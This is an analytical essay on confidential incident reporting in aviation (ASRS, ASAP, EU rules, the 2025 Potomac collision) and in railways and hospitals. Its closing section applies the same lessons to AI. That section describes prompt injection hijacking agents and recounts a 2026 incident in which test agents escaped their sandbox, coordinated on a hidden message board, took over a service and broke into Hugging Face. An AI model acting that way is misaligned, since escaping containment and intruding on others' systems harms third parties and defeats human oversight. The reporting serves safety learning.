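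NASA had no power over anyone's licence. Its Ames Research Center in California already studied human error and had begun an anonymous reporting scheme modelled on a military one. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002, adds that the agency wanted the reports for its own research. The FAA and NASA signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, had insisted on strong promises of immunity despite what Connell called a "significant bureaucratic battle".

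Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. NASA sent 130 alert bulletins about hazards described in the reports and received replies to 108. In 70 of those cases, somebody was taking action. The contrast with the lack of reports to the FAA suggests that who received the reports mattered a great deal. It was not a clean test, though, because Dow was pressing for stronger immunity at the same time, and an industry advisory committee was recommending the new system to pilots and their unions.

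### From the report form to the database

Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting* describes a pilot's report that a patch of concrete beside runway 25L at Los Angeles International Airport looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A crew that turned onto it could run off the pavement. Nothing had gone wrong and nobody had broken a rule, but ASRS accepts reports of hazards as well as mistakes.

Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and anyone else can file a report online or on paper. The form takes about half an hour to complete. A strip at the top is for the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers. The middle is for facts such as the weather and the type of aircraft, and the bottom is for the reporter's account of what happened.

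ASRS staff stamp each report with the date and time it arrived. Two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The senior analysts are pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics with more than 30 years' experience each, and Hooey describes their assistants as commercial pilots and flight instructors. The analysts first look for any hazard dangerous enough to pass on at once. If they find one, they remove the identifying details and send an alert message to an organization that can act on it. They send an Alert Bulletin for an urgent hazard and a For Your Information notice for a less urgent one. In the Los Angeles case, they sent a notice to the airport manager in January 2023.

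Analysts assign every report to a broad category but select only some for full analysis. They combine reports about the same event, so that a pilot's account and a controller's can form one record. They may also call the reporter. In one case a drone pilot wrote that colleagues had been flying at a model-aircraft field because their company had told them the field's FAA authorization covered them. When an analyst called, the pilot confirmed that the authorization did not cover them. Analysts could not make such a call under a fully anonymous scheme, like the one at United in 1974.

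The analysts then remove names, employers and other identifying details, and make dates and times less precise. In the published version, an airport often becomes "ZZZ". They mail the stamped strip back to the reporter as a receipt, and NASA keeps no copy. Once the coded record has passed a final check and entered the database, NASA destroys the original. This protects the reporter, but it also means nobody can call back with more questions if a later event makes the report look more important. The FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

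The public can search the database and had done so more than 420,000 times by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The database contains only about 7 percent of the reports received. NASA also prints extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, so that pilots can learn from mistakes made at other airlines.

### What ASRS cannot do

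ASRS cannot order changes and does not issue formal recommendations. In an alert message, it only asks the recipient to look into a problem. The airport in Los Angeles replied that the concrete was part of a road tunnel and could not be removed, and that its markings already met the standards. It still promised to enlarge the painted X on the concrete and move it closer to the runway. Koteskey counts this as corrective action, although the reply did not confirm that the airport had done the work.

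In another case the hazard did go away. Pilots over the California desert reported blinding light from the mirrors of a solar power plant, whose construction the FAA had approved. ASRS had no authority over the plant but could warn those who did, and it issued an alert. The complaints also reached the California Energy Commission. The plant had been pointing its mirrors in random directions when it did not need their light. The mirrors were eventually repositioned so that they no longer did this, and AOPA reports that complaints then declined, which is some evidence that the fix worked.

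Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, thought that the people who run aviation should decide what to do with the reports, because any change raises questions of cost and feasibility. He also thought the reporting system had to stay "objective and dispassionate" to be credible. He had a point, because if NASA could ground an aircraft or close a runway, airlines would have reason to fight its findings, and pilots might start to see NASA as a second regulator.

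Confidential reporting works badly when the people with authority already know about a hazard and leave it alone. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), the August issue of *CALLBACK*, prints a report from an air traffic controller about the approach to Teterboro, a busy airport in New Jersey. A jet was descending towards the runway when a second aircraft, whose pilot was flying by sight, crossed its path on a collision course and then apparently climbed out of the way. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," wrote the controller, who begged somebody to review the approach. NASA does not verify the reports it prints. If this one is accurate, then, as with the foam strikes before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, more reports will not solve the problem.

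### Limited immunity

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular now in force, describes two protections for pilots who report mistakes. First, the FAA will not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take action against anyone. This protection is also a federal regulation, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets certain conditions.

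The same issue of *CALLBACK* includes an example of the kind of mistake these rules are meant for. A private pilot flying up the California coast called controllers at least four times for permission to cross the airspace around Monterey airport, but got no answer. The pilot descended to pass under the outer part of that airspace, turned to stay within gliding distance of land, and strayed half a mile into the inner part for about a minute. The pilot blamed both poor awareness of the airspace and bad radio reception along that stretch of coast, and suggested a site for a new transmitter. Radar would have shown the intrusion but not the reasons for it. If the FAA pursued the case, it could use the radar data but not the pilot's report, and the pilot could ask for any penalty to be waived.

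According to the circular, the waiver is justified because filing a report shows a "constructive attitude", which tends to prevent future violations. The circular does not give reasons for the individual conditions, but the likely ones are fairly clear.

1. The violation must have been inadvertent and not deliberate. The threat of a penalty can discourage somebody from choosing to break a rule, but it does much less to prevent a slip. Without this condition, a pilot could also plan a violation and file the form afterwards.

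2. It must not have involved a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence. Police and accident investigators need to know who was involved, and an accident will usually come to light without a voluntary report. A pilot who lacks the skill to fly safely is still dangerous after an honest confession.

3. The FAA must not have found, in an earlier enforcement action, that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event. A constructive attitude is less convincing the second time. Because the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, one waiver can use up a person's protection for the next five years. People can still file as many reports as they like.

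4. The person must prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done. The deadline means that NASA gets the account while memories are fresh, and it stops people from waiting to see whether the FAA has noticed. Since NASA keeps no record of who reported, the stamped strip is the proof. A law firm's article, Shackelford's *Changes to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities for Mechanics*, says that an earlier change to the wording on timing may help mechanics, presumably because they can learn of a mistake long after making it.

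Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name still attached, and the FAA gets a copy of both. The form carries a warning about this in capital letters. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme.

The current terms are narrower than the original ones. In 1976 reporters were promised immunity from disciplinary action for violations, but in May 1979 FAA head Langhorne Bond announced a plan to modify the scheme. The term "immunity" is still used, although a pilot can now keep the certificate and still have a violation on record.

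### Who reports, and how often

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now usually gets more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The table uses figures from the April and August issues of *CALLBACK* to show who sent reports in two months of 2026.

| Reporters | February 2026 | June 2026 | Share of June total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 5,792 | 48% |
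| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 2,022 | 17% |
| General aviation pilots | 1,418 | 1,896 | 16% |
| Military and other | 672 | 1,218 | 10% |
| Controllers | 266 | 432 | 4% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 343 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 260 | 289 | 2% |
| Total | 8,846 | 11,992 | 100% |

NASA issued 35 alerts in June 2026, or about one for every 340 reports it received that month.

Airlines now forward most of the reports that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to justify collecting the data, estimates up to 126,000 reports a year, with 107,100 forwarded from airlines' own reporting programmes and only 240 arriving on paper. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

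AOPA calls it a myth that pilots file reports mainly to protect themselves, since about 42 percent of reports don't involve breaking a rule. Most reports do, however, and AOPA says in the same article that some people file for immunity. The motive may not matter much for learning, provided the account is honest.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of reports depends partly on the number of flights, so it does not directly measure how dangerous flying is. Reports rose by 36 percent between February and June 2026, but June is two days longer than February, and people fly more in summer. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because there were far fewer flights during the pandemic.

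Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would remove that problem, but a more serious one would remain because nobody knows what share of events people report. Suppose pilots make a certain error 1,000 times in a year and report 5 percent of cases, giving 50 reports. The next year, better training reduces the errors to 700, while a publicity campaign raises the share reported to 10 percent. Reports rise to 70 even though pilots made fewer errors. Differences between groups are just as hard to interpret. Mechanics sent only 2 percent of the June reports, which could be because they make few mistakes, are fewer in number, or are less used to reporting.

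People tend to interpret changes in the number of incident reports in whichever way is more encouraging. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture" and compared the total with 2020, the low point of the pandemic, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter operators, had fewer reports in 2025, and its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls this an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. Both may be right, but if more reports and fewer reports are both good news, the count alone is a poor measure of safety. The foundation also says it will check whether its members are getting tired of reporting, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) had already raised the possibility that participation was dropping.

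Report counts have other problems. Several people may report the same event; the foundation's programme received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. Nobody investigates most ASRS reports, and even honest reporters misjudge what happened. According to the FAA, senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. The FAA advises against using ASRS to measure trends or distributions but considers it very effective for finding hazards and accident precursors.

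ASRS reports can establish only the minimum number of times a precursor occurred. If 50 accurate reports describe 50 separate events, at least 50 events occurred, and there may have been thousands.

### Airline programmes with the regulator in the room

Most of the reports that airlines forward come from Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). An airline sets one up by agreement with the FAA and usually with a union. Employees report to the airline, and a committee with one member each from the company, the union and the FAA reviews the reports and tries to agree on a response. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not seek a penalty, and the employee might get extra training. Committees reject reports that involve crimes, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification, or intentional disregard for safety.

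As in the arrangement that failed in 1975, the regulator sees the reports. But the FAA is now one of three parties and has signed an agreement about what it will do, and a union representative is there to hold it to that agreement. Judging by the number of reports, employees seem to accept this. The FAA is still extending the model. Its January 2026 notice, *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program* (2026), gave instructions for corporations to set up one programme covering several eligible companies.

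Unlike ASRS, an ASAP lets the airline change its own procedures the same week. Because the committee can find out who reported, it can also retrain one person or notice when someone keeps making the same error. The NASA paper from about 2002 also lists weaknesses. Worries about lawsuits can distort an internal investigation, reporters may be less open with their employer, and the company may be tempted to bury something embarrassing. The main weakness is that other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its reports, which was the problem with United's internal programme in 1974. Forwarding reports to ASRS addresses only this last weakness.

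### The European Union's mixture of duty and protection

ASRS and ASAP are voluntary, but the European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes some reporting compulsory. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and certain other staff must report events on an official list within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their organization then has 72 hours to notify the national authority. Organizations must also run a voluntary reporting system for everything else, including hazards that have not yet caused an event.

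The regulation also sets deadlines for follow-up. An organization that finds an actual or potential risk must send its authority the preliminary results of its analysis and any planned action within 30 days, and should normally send the final results within three months. ASRS sets no comparable deadlines because it cannot require recipients of its alerts to reply. The regulation's deadlines do not require the organization to fix the hazard by a set date, but having to report to a regulator makes the hazard harder to ignore.

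The protections rest on "just culture", a policy of not punishing honest error while still punishing recklessness and intent. Koteskey quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, "an atmosphere of trust" in which people are encouraged to provide safety information. That definition omits the limits on protection, which the EU regulation includes. Under the regulation, front-line staff should not be punished for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

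An employer may not penalize staff because of a report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk that any responsible professional would have avoided. Each organization must consult staff representatives and then write internal rules explaining how it will apply this protection. Governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because somebody reported it. This restriction is subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor in some countries may still be able to act.

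| | ASRS | ASAP | Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | None | For listed staff and events |
| Receiver | NASA | Airline, with a joint committee | Employer or authority |
| Protection | FAA ignores the report and may waive a penalty | FAA seeks no penalty in accepted cases | No punishment for honest error, subject to criminal law |
| Power to make changes | None | Airline can change its own practices | Employer can act, and the authority oversees it |

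Billings did not favour mandatory reporting, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. A law can require a pilot to send a form, but it is much harder to require a frank explanation of why something went wrong, and a frightened pilot can comply while saying very little. But a purely voluntary system gets no reports from people who choose not to report. The EU's combination therefore seems sensible, because compulsory reports give the authorities a more complete record of serious events and the protections give people some reason to be candid.

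### Does immunity shelter careless people?

One objection to all these schemes is that they let careless people off. The ASRS waiver partly addresses this by excluding pilots who broke a rule on purpose, showed incompetence or have a recent violation on record. But it still covers "inadvertent" violations, many of which involve carelessness. A pilot who accidentally breaks an airspace rule after failing to study the airspace before the flight can get the same waiver as a well-prepared pilot who makes the same mistake. The EU's exception for gross negligence addresses carelessness more directly, although someone has to decide how bad the negligence was.

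The usual reply is that if the FAA penalized people on the basis of their own reports, most would stop reporting, and the FAA would lose the information and have nobody to punish. The shortage of reports in 1975 is good evidence for this. The argument is a strong justification for the ban on using the report itself to penalize the person who filed it.

This argument is less convincing as a defence of the penalty waiver, because the waiver applies when the FAA has learned of the violation some other way and could punish the pilot without using the report. The FAA gives up a penalty it could have imposed, and in return it gets reports from people who fear that radar or a colleague has already exposed them and who would otherwise keep quiet. The concession is small, since the violation can still go on record and the pilot cannot receive another waiver for five years.

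A careless pilot whom nobody else notices is a harder case. The pilot could report the same mistake to ASRS ten times without NASA knowing, because NASA returns every identification strip and keeps no names. An ASAP committee would be more likely to spot the pattern, but ASAP brings an employer and a regulator closer to the reporter's identity. Abolishing ASRS would not expose the pilot either, because the FAA still would not know about the mistakes. It would also prevent other pilots from learning from the reports.

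## Whether reports lead to change and fewer accidents

For a report to remove a hazard, somebody has to notice that the report belongs to a pattern, and an office with enough power and money has to take responsibility for the hazard. That office then has to make a change and check that it worked. This process broke down at several points before 29 January 2025, when an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Pilots and controllers had been reporting near misses between helicopters and airplanes there for decades.

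### A helicopter route under an approach path

Helicopters over Washington followed routes printed on an FAA chart. Route 4 ran along the east bank of the Potomac, across the river from the airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 descended over the same stretch of river. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal descent, and closer if it flew farther out over the water.

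The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, although several Army pilots believed that staying below 200 feet would do so. They usually stayed apart through "visual separation", in which a helicopter crew told the controller that they could see the airplane and would stay clear of it. The Black Hawk's crew said this twice on the night of the collision. Jennifer Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the crew's instructor pilot had probably picked out the wrong set of lights. The helicopter's altimeter also probably read about 100 feet low. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

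The table shows the number of helicopter-airplane encounters near the airport that the NTSB found in each source. ASIAS is an FAA-supported programme that pools safety data from more than 250 organizations, including 45 airlines.

| Source | Period | Encounters | Who held the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
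| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| ASRS | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Cockpit commands to climb or descend | 2021 – 2024 | 78 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 500 feet, Routes 1 and 4 only | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 348 | FAA air traffic staff |

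The rows overlap, so they cannot be added up. Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses, although the radar data do not show whether a helicopter crew was watching the airplane. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

### Seeing the pattern

Individual reports were easy to miss, since only about one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory reports for the area concerned a helicopter and an airplane coming too close. Radar data would have made the pattern much clearer, but before the crash the FAA had not counted such encounters using the system that supplied the table's last row.

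Another FAA system, called ARIA, automatically picked out risky encounters for a person to review. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a few months after the crash. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. A crew using visual separation could follow the rules and still pass very close to an airplane.

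Comparing airports by their collision-avoidance alerts would have understated the risk at Washington National. An airliner's collision-avoidance system issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously near. Near Washington National it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system gives no such instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33 far below that. ASIAS analysts found some risk farther up and down the river, where airplanes were higher, but could not detect it beside the runway.

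### Owning the hazard

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet had a near miss in the area where the 2025 collision happened. Controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group that year and proposed moving Route 4 east, over an interstate highway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay where it was for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB could not obtain records of the requests or any replies, so the account of them relies on the members' memories.

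In 2022 the group proposed a much simpler change: that the FAA mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The group had identified them from ARIA's alerts, and one was the place where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The same package included new boundaries for helicopter zones, prompted by noise complaints. The FAA changed the boundaries but refused to add the hotspots, because its chart specifications used the term only for places on the ground. A different label might have met that objection.

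The controllers knew the most about the hazard but could not move the route. Moving it required approval from FAA regional directors, who were also supposed to review the chart every year. The FAA could not produce a record of any of these reviews.

Nobody outside the FAA had all the information. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports and alerts but had no access to the FAA's radar counts. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. This is only one case, but it suggests that telling the people involved can sometimes be enough to prompt a change.

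The Army also had a funding problem. Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data from its aircraft, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for this. Monitoring would probably have revealed that helicopters often flew too high. In the FAA's radar data, 260 of 523 flights along the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

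In 2023 the tower also dropped a logging requirement, which made its decisions harder to check. Until then, supervisors had to record when and why they had one controller handle both helicopters and airplanes. One controller was doing both jobs on the night of the collision, although the tower had enough staff to split them.

### What changed after the collision

The FAA immediately restricted helicopter flights around the airport. On 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It later removed the rest of Route 4 and all of Route 6.

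The first removal came 44 days after the collision, but about 12 years after controllers had first proposed moving the route. Comparing the two delays is a little unfair, because the 67 deaths made the FAA willing to accept more inconvenience. The NTSB also warned that police and medical helicopters needed an alternative, and the FAA did not report having created one until January 2026. Still, the FAA evidently could do without the route. Even before the collision, anyone could have worked out the 75-foot gap from the chart and the angle of descent.

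In April 2025 the FAA published a national study of helicopter routes based on the kind of proximity data it had previously neglected. Homendy said the study left out Washington National. The FAA later said it had analysed that airspace separately, but it had not given the NTSB the analysis by the time of the final report.

The NTSB's web page *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the agency's 50 recommendations. In one, the NTSB asks the FAA to define close encounters objectively and keep a public database of where they happen. In another, it asks the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near midair collision while the data still exist. According to the page, the probable cause includes the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations to reduce the risk.

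### Airports and public-records laws

Airports want reports from pilots, airlines and others because they can respond by repainting a marking, moving a sign or retraining the drivers of ground vehicles. At a Senate hearing on near misses in June 2026, Todd Hauptli, head of the American Association of Airport Executives, said that airports were not getting all the information they wanted. According to AVweb, he partly blamed public-records laws. Most large US airports are public bodies, so pilots, airlines and others fear that anything they share with an airport could end up in the news.

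Chris Sununu, who heads the airlines' trade association, told the same hearing that the data existed and that there were hundreds of near misses "every single day", far more than the public hears about. If he is right, enough reports are being collected but too few are shared.

Hauptli's association wants Congress to stop airports from disclosing data from their safety programmes to anyone except certain operators certified by the FAA. Its worry that disclosure would discourage reporting is plausible, since the FAA's own attempt to collect reports in 1975 failed because pilots did not trust the recipient. But a broad ban could also hide an airport's failure to act. Protecting reports is compatible with the NTSB's proposed public database. Radar records an encounter whether or not the pilots report it, so publishing its location should not discourage reporting. A law could keep names and written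 accounts confidential while letting the public see the number of encounters and how the airport responded.

### Do reporting systems reduce accidents?

The best-known attempt to measure a reporting system's effect comes from US railways. The Federal Railroad Administration tried out its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) at sites run by Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. Employees report in confidence, and a team from the union, management and the agency looks for root causes. The railway is then supposed to correct the problem, track the result and tell employees what happened. C3RS therefore covers the steps that ASRS leaves to others.

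At one of the four railways, derailments fell by about 15 percent, according to Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads*. Employee surveys there also showed improvement on all nine measured aspects of safety culture. The researchers concluded that extending C3RS to all railways would be worth the cost.

The decline is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison at one railway is weak evidence that the trial caused it. Train accidents were falling across the United States for much of this period, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. A railway that volunteers for such a trial may also be making other improvements. If it joined after an unusually bad period, its record would probably have improved without the trial.

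Accidents can also fall by chance. Suppose a railway had 100 derailments before the programme and 85 afterwards, with the same traffic. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. With 400 derailments before and 340 after, also a 15 percent fall, a gap at least as large as this one would appear only about 3 percent of the time.

In one site evaluation, the evaluators divided derailments by the number of cars moved and compared the periods before and after the first corrective action. This was a sensible dividing point, because a report cannot prevent accidents until somebody acts on it. At another stage they counted only derailments caused by trains running through a switch set against them. This narrower count is a better test if the corrections were aimed at that kind of accident. The best test would be to start the programme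 at randomly chosen sites and compare them with sites still waiting to start.

The Federal Railroad Administration's later *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) was meant to record how a C3RS trial at one large freight railway was going and to suggest improvements. Researchers collected information from the railway's safety managers and review-team members. Such a study can show whether people are running the system properly, but not whether it prevents accidents.

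For aviation, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* whether US airlines had fewer accidents after gaining experience of various kinds of trouble. They used data from 1990 to 2007 and a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for analysing counts of rare events. In outline, the model is

log(expected accidents) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + other factors

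where x₁ is past accidents, x₂ is past near misses with obvious danger, and x₃ is past near misses without it. Each airline has its own value of a, so the model compares an airline with itself at other times and ignores permanent differences between airlines. A negative b means that experience of that kind comes before fewer accidents.

The airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other companies'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. This fits the pattern expected from near-miss bias, and the data come from real airlines over 18 years rather than from students reading about hurricanes.

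This design is stronger than the railway comparison because it covers many companies and controls for fixed differences between them. It still cannot rule out the effects of changes at an airline over time, such as new management or closer attention from the FAA after a frightening event. The last result also may not mean that the airlines neglected much, since near misses with no obvious danger may have contained less to learn. To find out, researchers would need to know which of those near misses shared causes with later accidents.

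### Hospitals and the flood of reports

Hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems on a large scale, with disappointing results. In *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae argues that health care copied aviation's methods for collecting reports more successfully than its methods for investigating them. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated the number of reports as an achievement. They ended up with huge numbers of routine reports and too little time to look into the surprising ones. In his view, a reporting system should mainly help people notice new or poorly understood risks and begin investigating them.

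Arithmetic supports his argument. If a hospital receives 10,000 reports a year and has two investigators who need a week for each case, they can investigate about 100, or 1 percent. Another thousand reports about familiar kinds of falls would add almost nothing except sorting work. ASRS also analyses only a small share of its reports in full, but experienced specialists choose which ones.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, copied ASRS more closely. In May 2000 it agreed with NASA to set up a Patient Safety Reporting System. Connell, who was running ASRS at the time, writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the new system benefited from a federal law protecting the department's safety data from use in lawsuits. She also writes that the reports were providing useful information, but she gives no figures on harm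 to patients.

Like ASRS, the new system left corrective action to others, which works only if somebody acts. In aviation, regulators, manufacturers and airlines can do this, at least in principle, but a hospital ward with a confusing drug label may have nobody comparable to turn to.

### What a rising count means

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports Amy Edmondson's study of drug errors in eight hospital units. The rate of detected errors varied roughly tenfold between units, and it was higher where nurses rated their manager's leadership and their working relationships more highly. Edmondson had expected the better-led units to have fewer errors.

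Edmondson suspected that the better-led units had higher error counts because their staff were more willing to talk about mistakes, not because they made more of them. The counts came partly from patients' charts and partly from what staff told the researchers, so openness could raise them. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or her hypothesis, then observed the units and interviewed staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

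With only eight units in the sample, a couple of unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern. The better-led units might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would create more opportunities for error. The second researcher's work makes candour the more likely explanation but does not prove it. A badly run unit can also have many reports because it makes many errors, so a high count alone is not a sign of good management.

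As with ASRS, a rise in reports can come from more events or from more reporting. To tell which, an organization needs a second count that does not depend on the same people's willingness to speak. If staff report a events, reviewers of patients' charts independently find b, and m events appear on both lists, then the total number of events is roughly

N ≈ ab / m

Suppose nurses on a ward report 50 errors in a year, reviewers find 80, and 20 are on both lists. The nurses reported a quarter of the errors the reviewers found, which suggests that their 50 reports are about a quarter of all errors, or about 200 in total. The next year nurses report 80, reviewers find 60, and 30 are on both lists. Now the nurses are reporting about half, and the estimated total is 160. Reports have risen by 60 percent while the estimated number of errors has fallen by 20 percent. The method assumes that the two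 lists are independent. If serious errors are more likely to appear on each list, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

Aviation can use radar as the second count, and the Army's experience in Washington shows why that would help. Its database had no near-miss reports from the area in more than five years, although military aircraft made about 79 percent of the helicopter flights on the Washington routes. The NTSB's chairwoman told Congress that close encounters involving Army helicopters later turned out to have been frequent, so they were going unreported. Pilots told investigators that they felt comfortable raising concerns with their commanders, so fear does not seem to have been the reason. They may have been unaware of some encounters and seen others as routine.

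Without a second count, the kinds of events reported give some indication of whether people have become more candid or the work more dangerous. If people have only become more candid, most of the additional reports should concern minor events they could have kept quiet before, while injuries and other events that are hard to hide should stay level. If injuries rise too, the danger has probably grown. A manager can also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they reported their last mistake, and check whether more people are reporting or the same few are reporting more often.

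None of these measures shows whether anyone is acting on the reports. To find out, an organization can track how long each known hazard stays open and whether the same event happens again after a fix. The proposal to move Route 4, for example, had been open for about 12 years.

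## How AI developers have responded to small failures

AI developers know about but have not fixed the hazard of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or document hijack an AI system that reads them. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger compared the industry's attitude to NASA's before the Challenger accident. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's term to growing over-reliance on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He is most concerned about agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or running code.

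Rehberger argues that companies know language models do not follow instructions reliably but let their output trigger consequential actions anyway. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies gradually drop human oversight. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) shares this worry in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before an attack causes serious economic harm.

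### What would show that developers have normalized prompt injection

Vaughan's term applies only if a company relaxed its own standard despite repeated signs of danger. The company's records would support Rehberger if they showed, for example, that it once required a person to approve every payment an agent made, then dropped the requirement because no customer had lost money, even though hidden instructions had kept fooling the agent in tests.

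The records would be evidence against his view if they showed that the company had dropped the requirement because attacks had become much less successful in tests, or because it had limited how much an agent could spend. A company that never set a limit may be reckless, but it has not relaxed a standard.

A lack of successful attacks is poor evidence of safety, because the number of successes depends on how many people are trying. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 documents, one in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, and one such attack in ten works. The chance that no attack succeeds is about 61 percent. If attackers then planted instructions in one document in 100, the same agent would suffer about 50 successful attacks over the next 50,000 documents. The agent would be no worse at resisting attacks than before, but its clean record would have been almost useless for predicting them.

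### The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed them, so the case does not test Rehberger's claim about prompt injection. The record of how OpenAI handled the series of anomalies is more detailed, and includes what people there noticed beforehand and what they decided.

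OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, without some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents escaped this environment, shared information on an improvised message board and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

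Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

The table shows the main warning signs in OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training tried to get around internet restrictions and left notes for other agents | Apparently nobody | None reported |
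| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | None reported; classification unknown |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Incident responders | They opened a security incident and rebuilt the service; tests resumed on 7 July |
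| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently nobody until after an alert on 19 July | None before the breach |

Another warning sign came on 26 May, when agents in a separate research project used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but it was still a precursor because agents used exposed credentials on the same platform in July.

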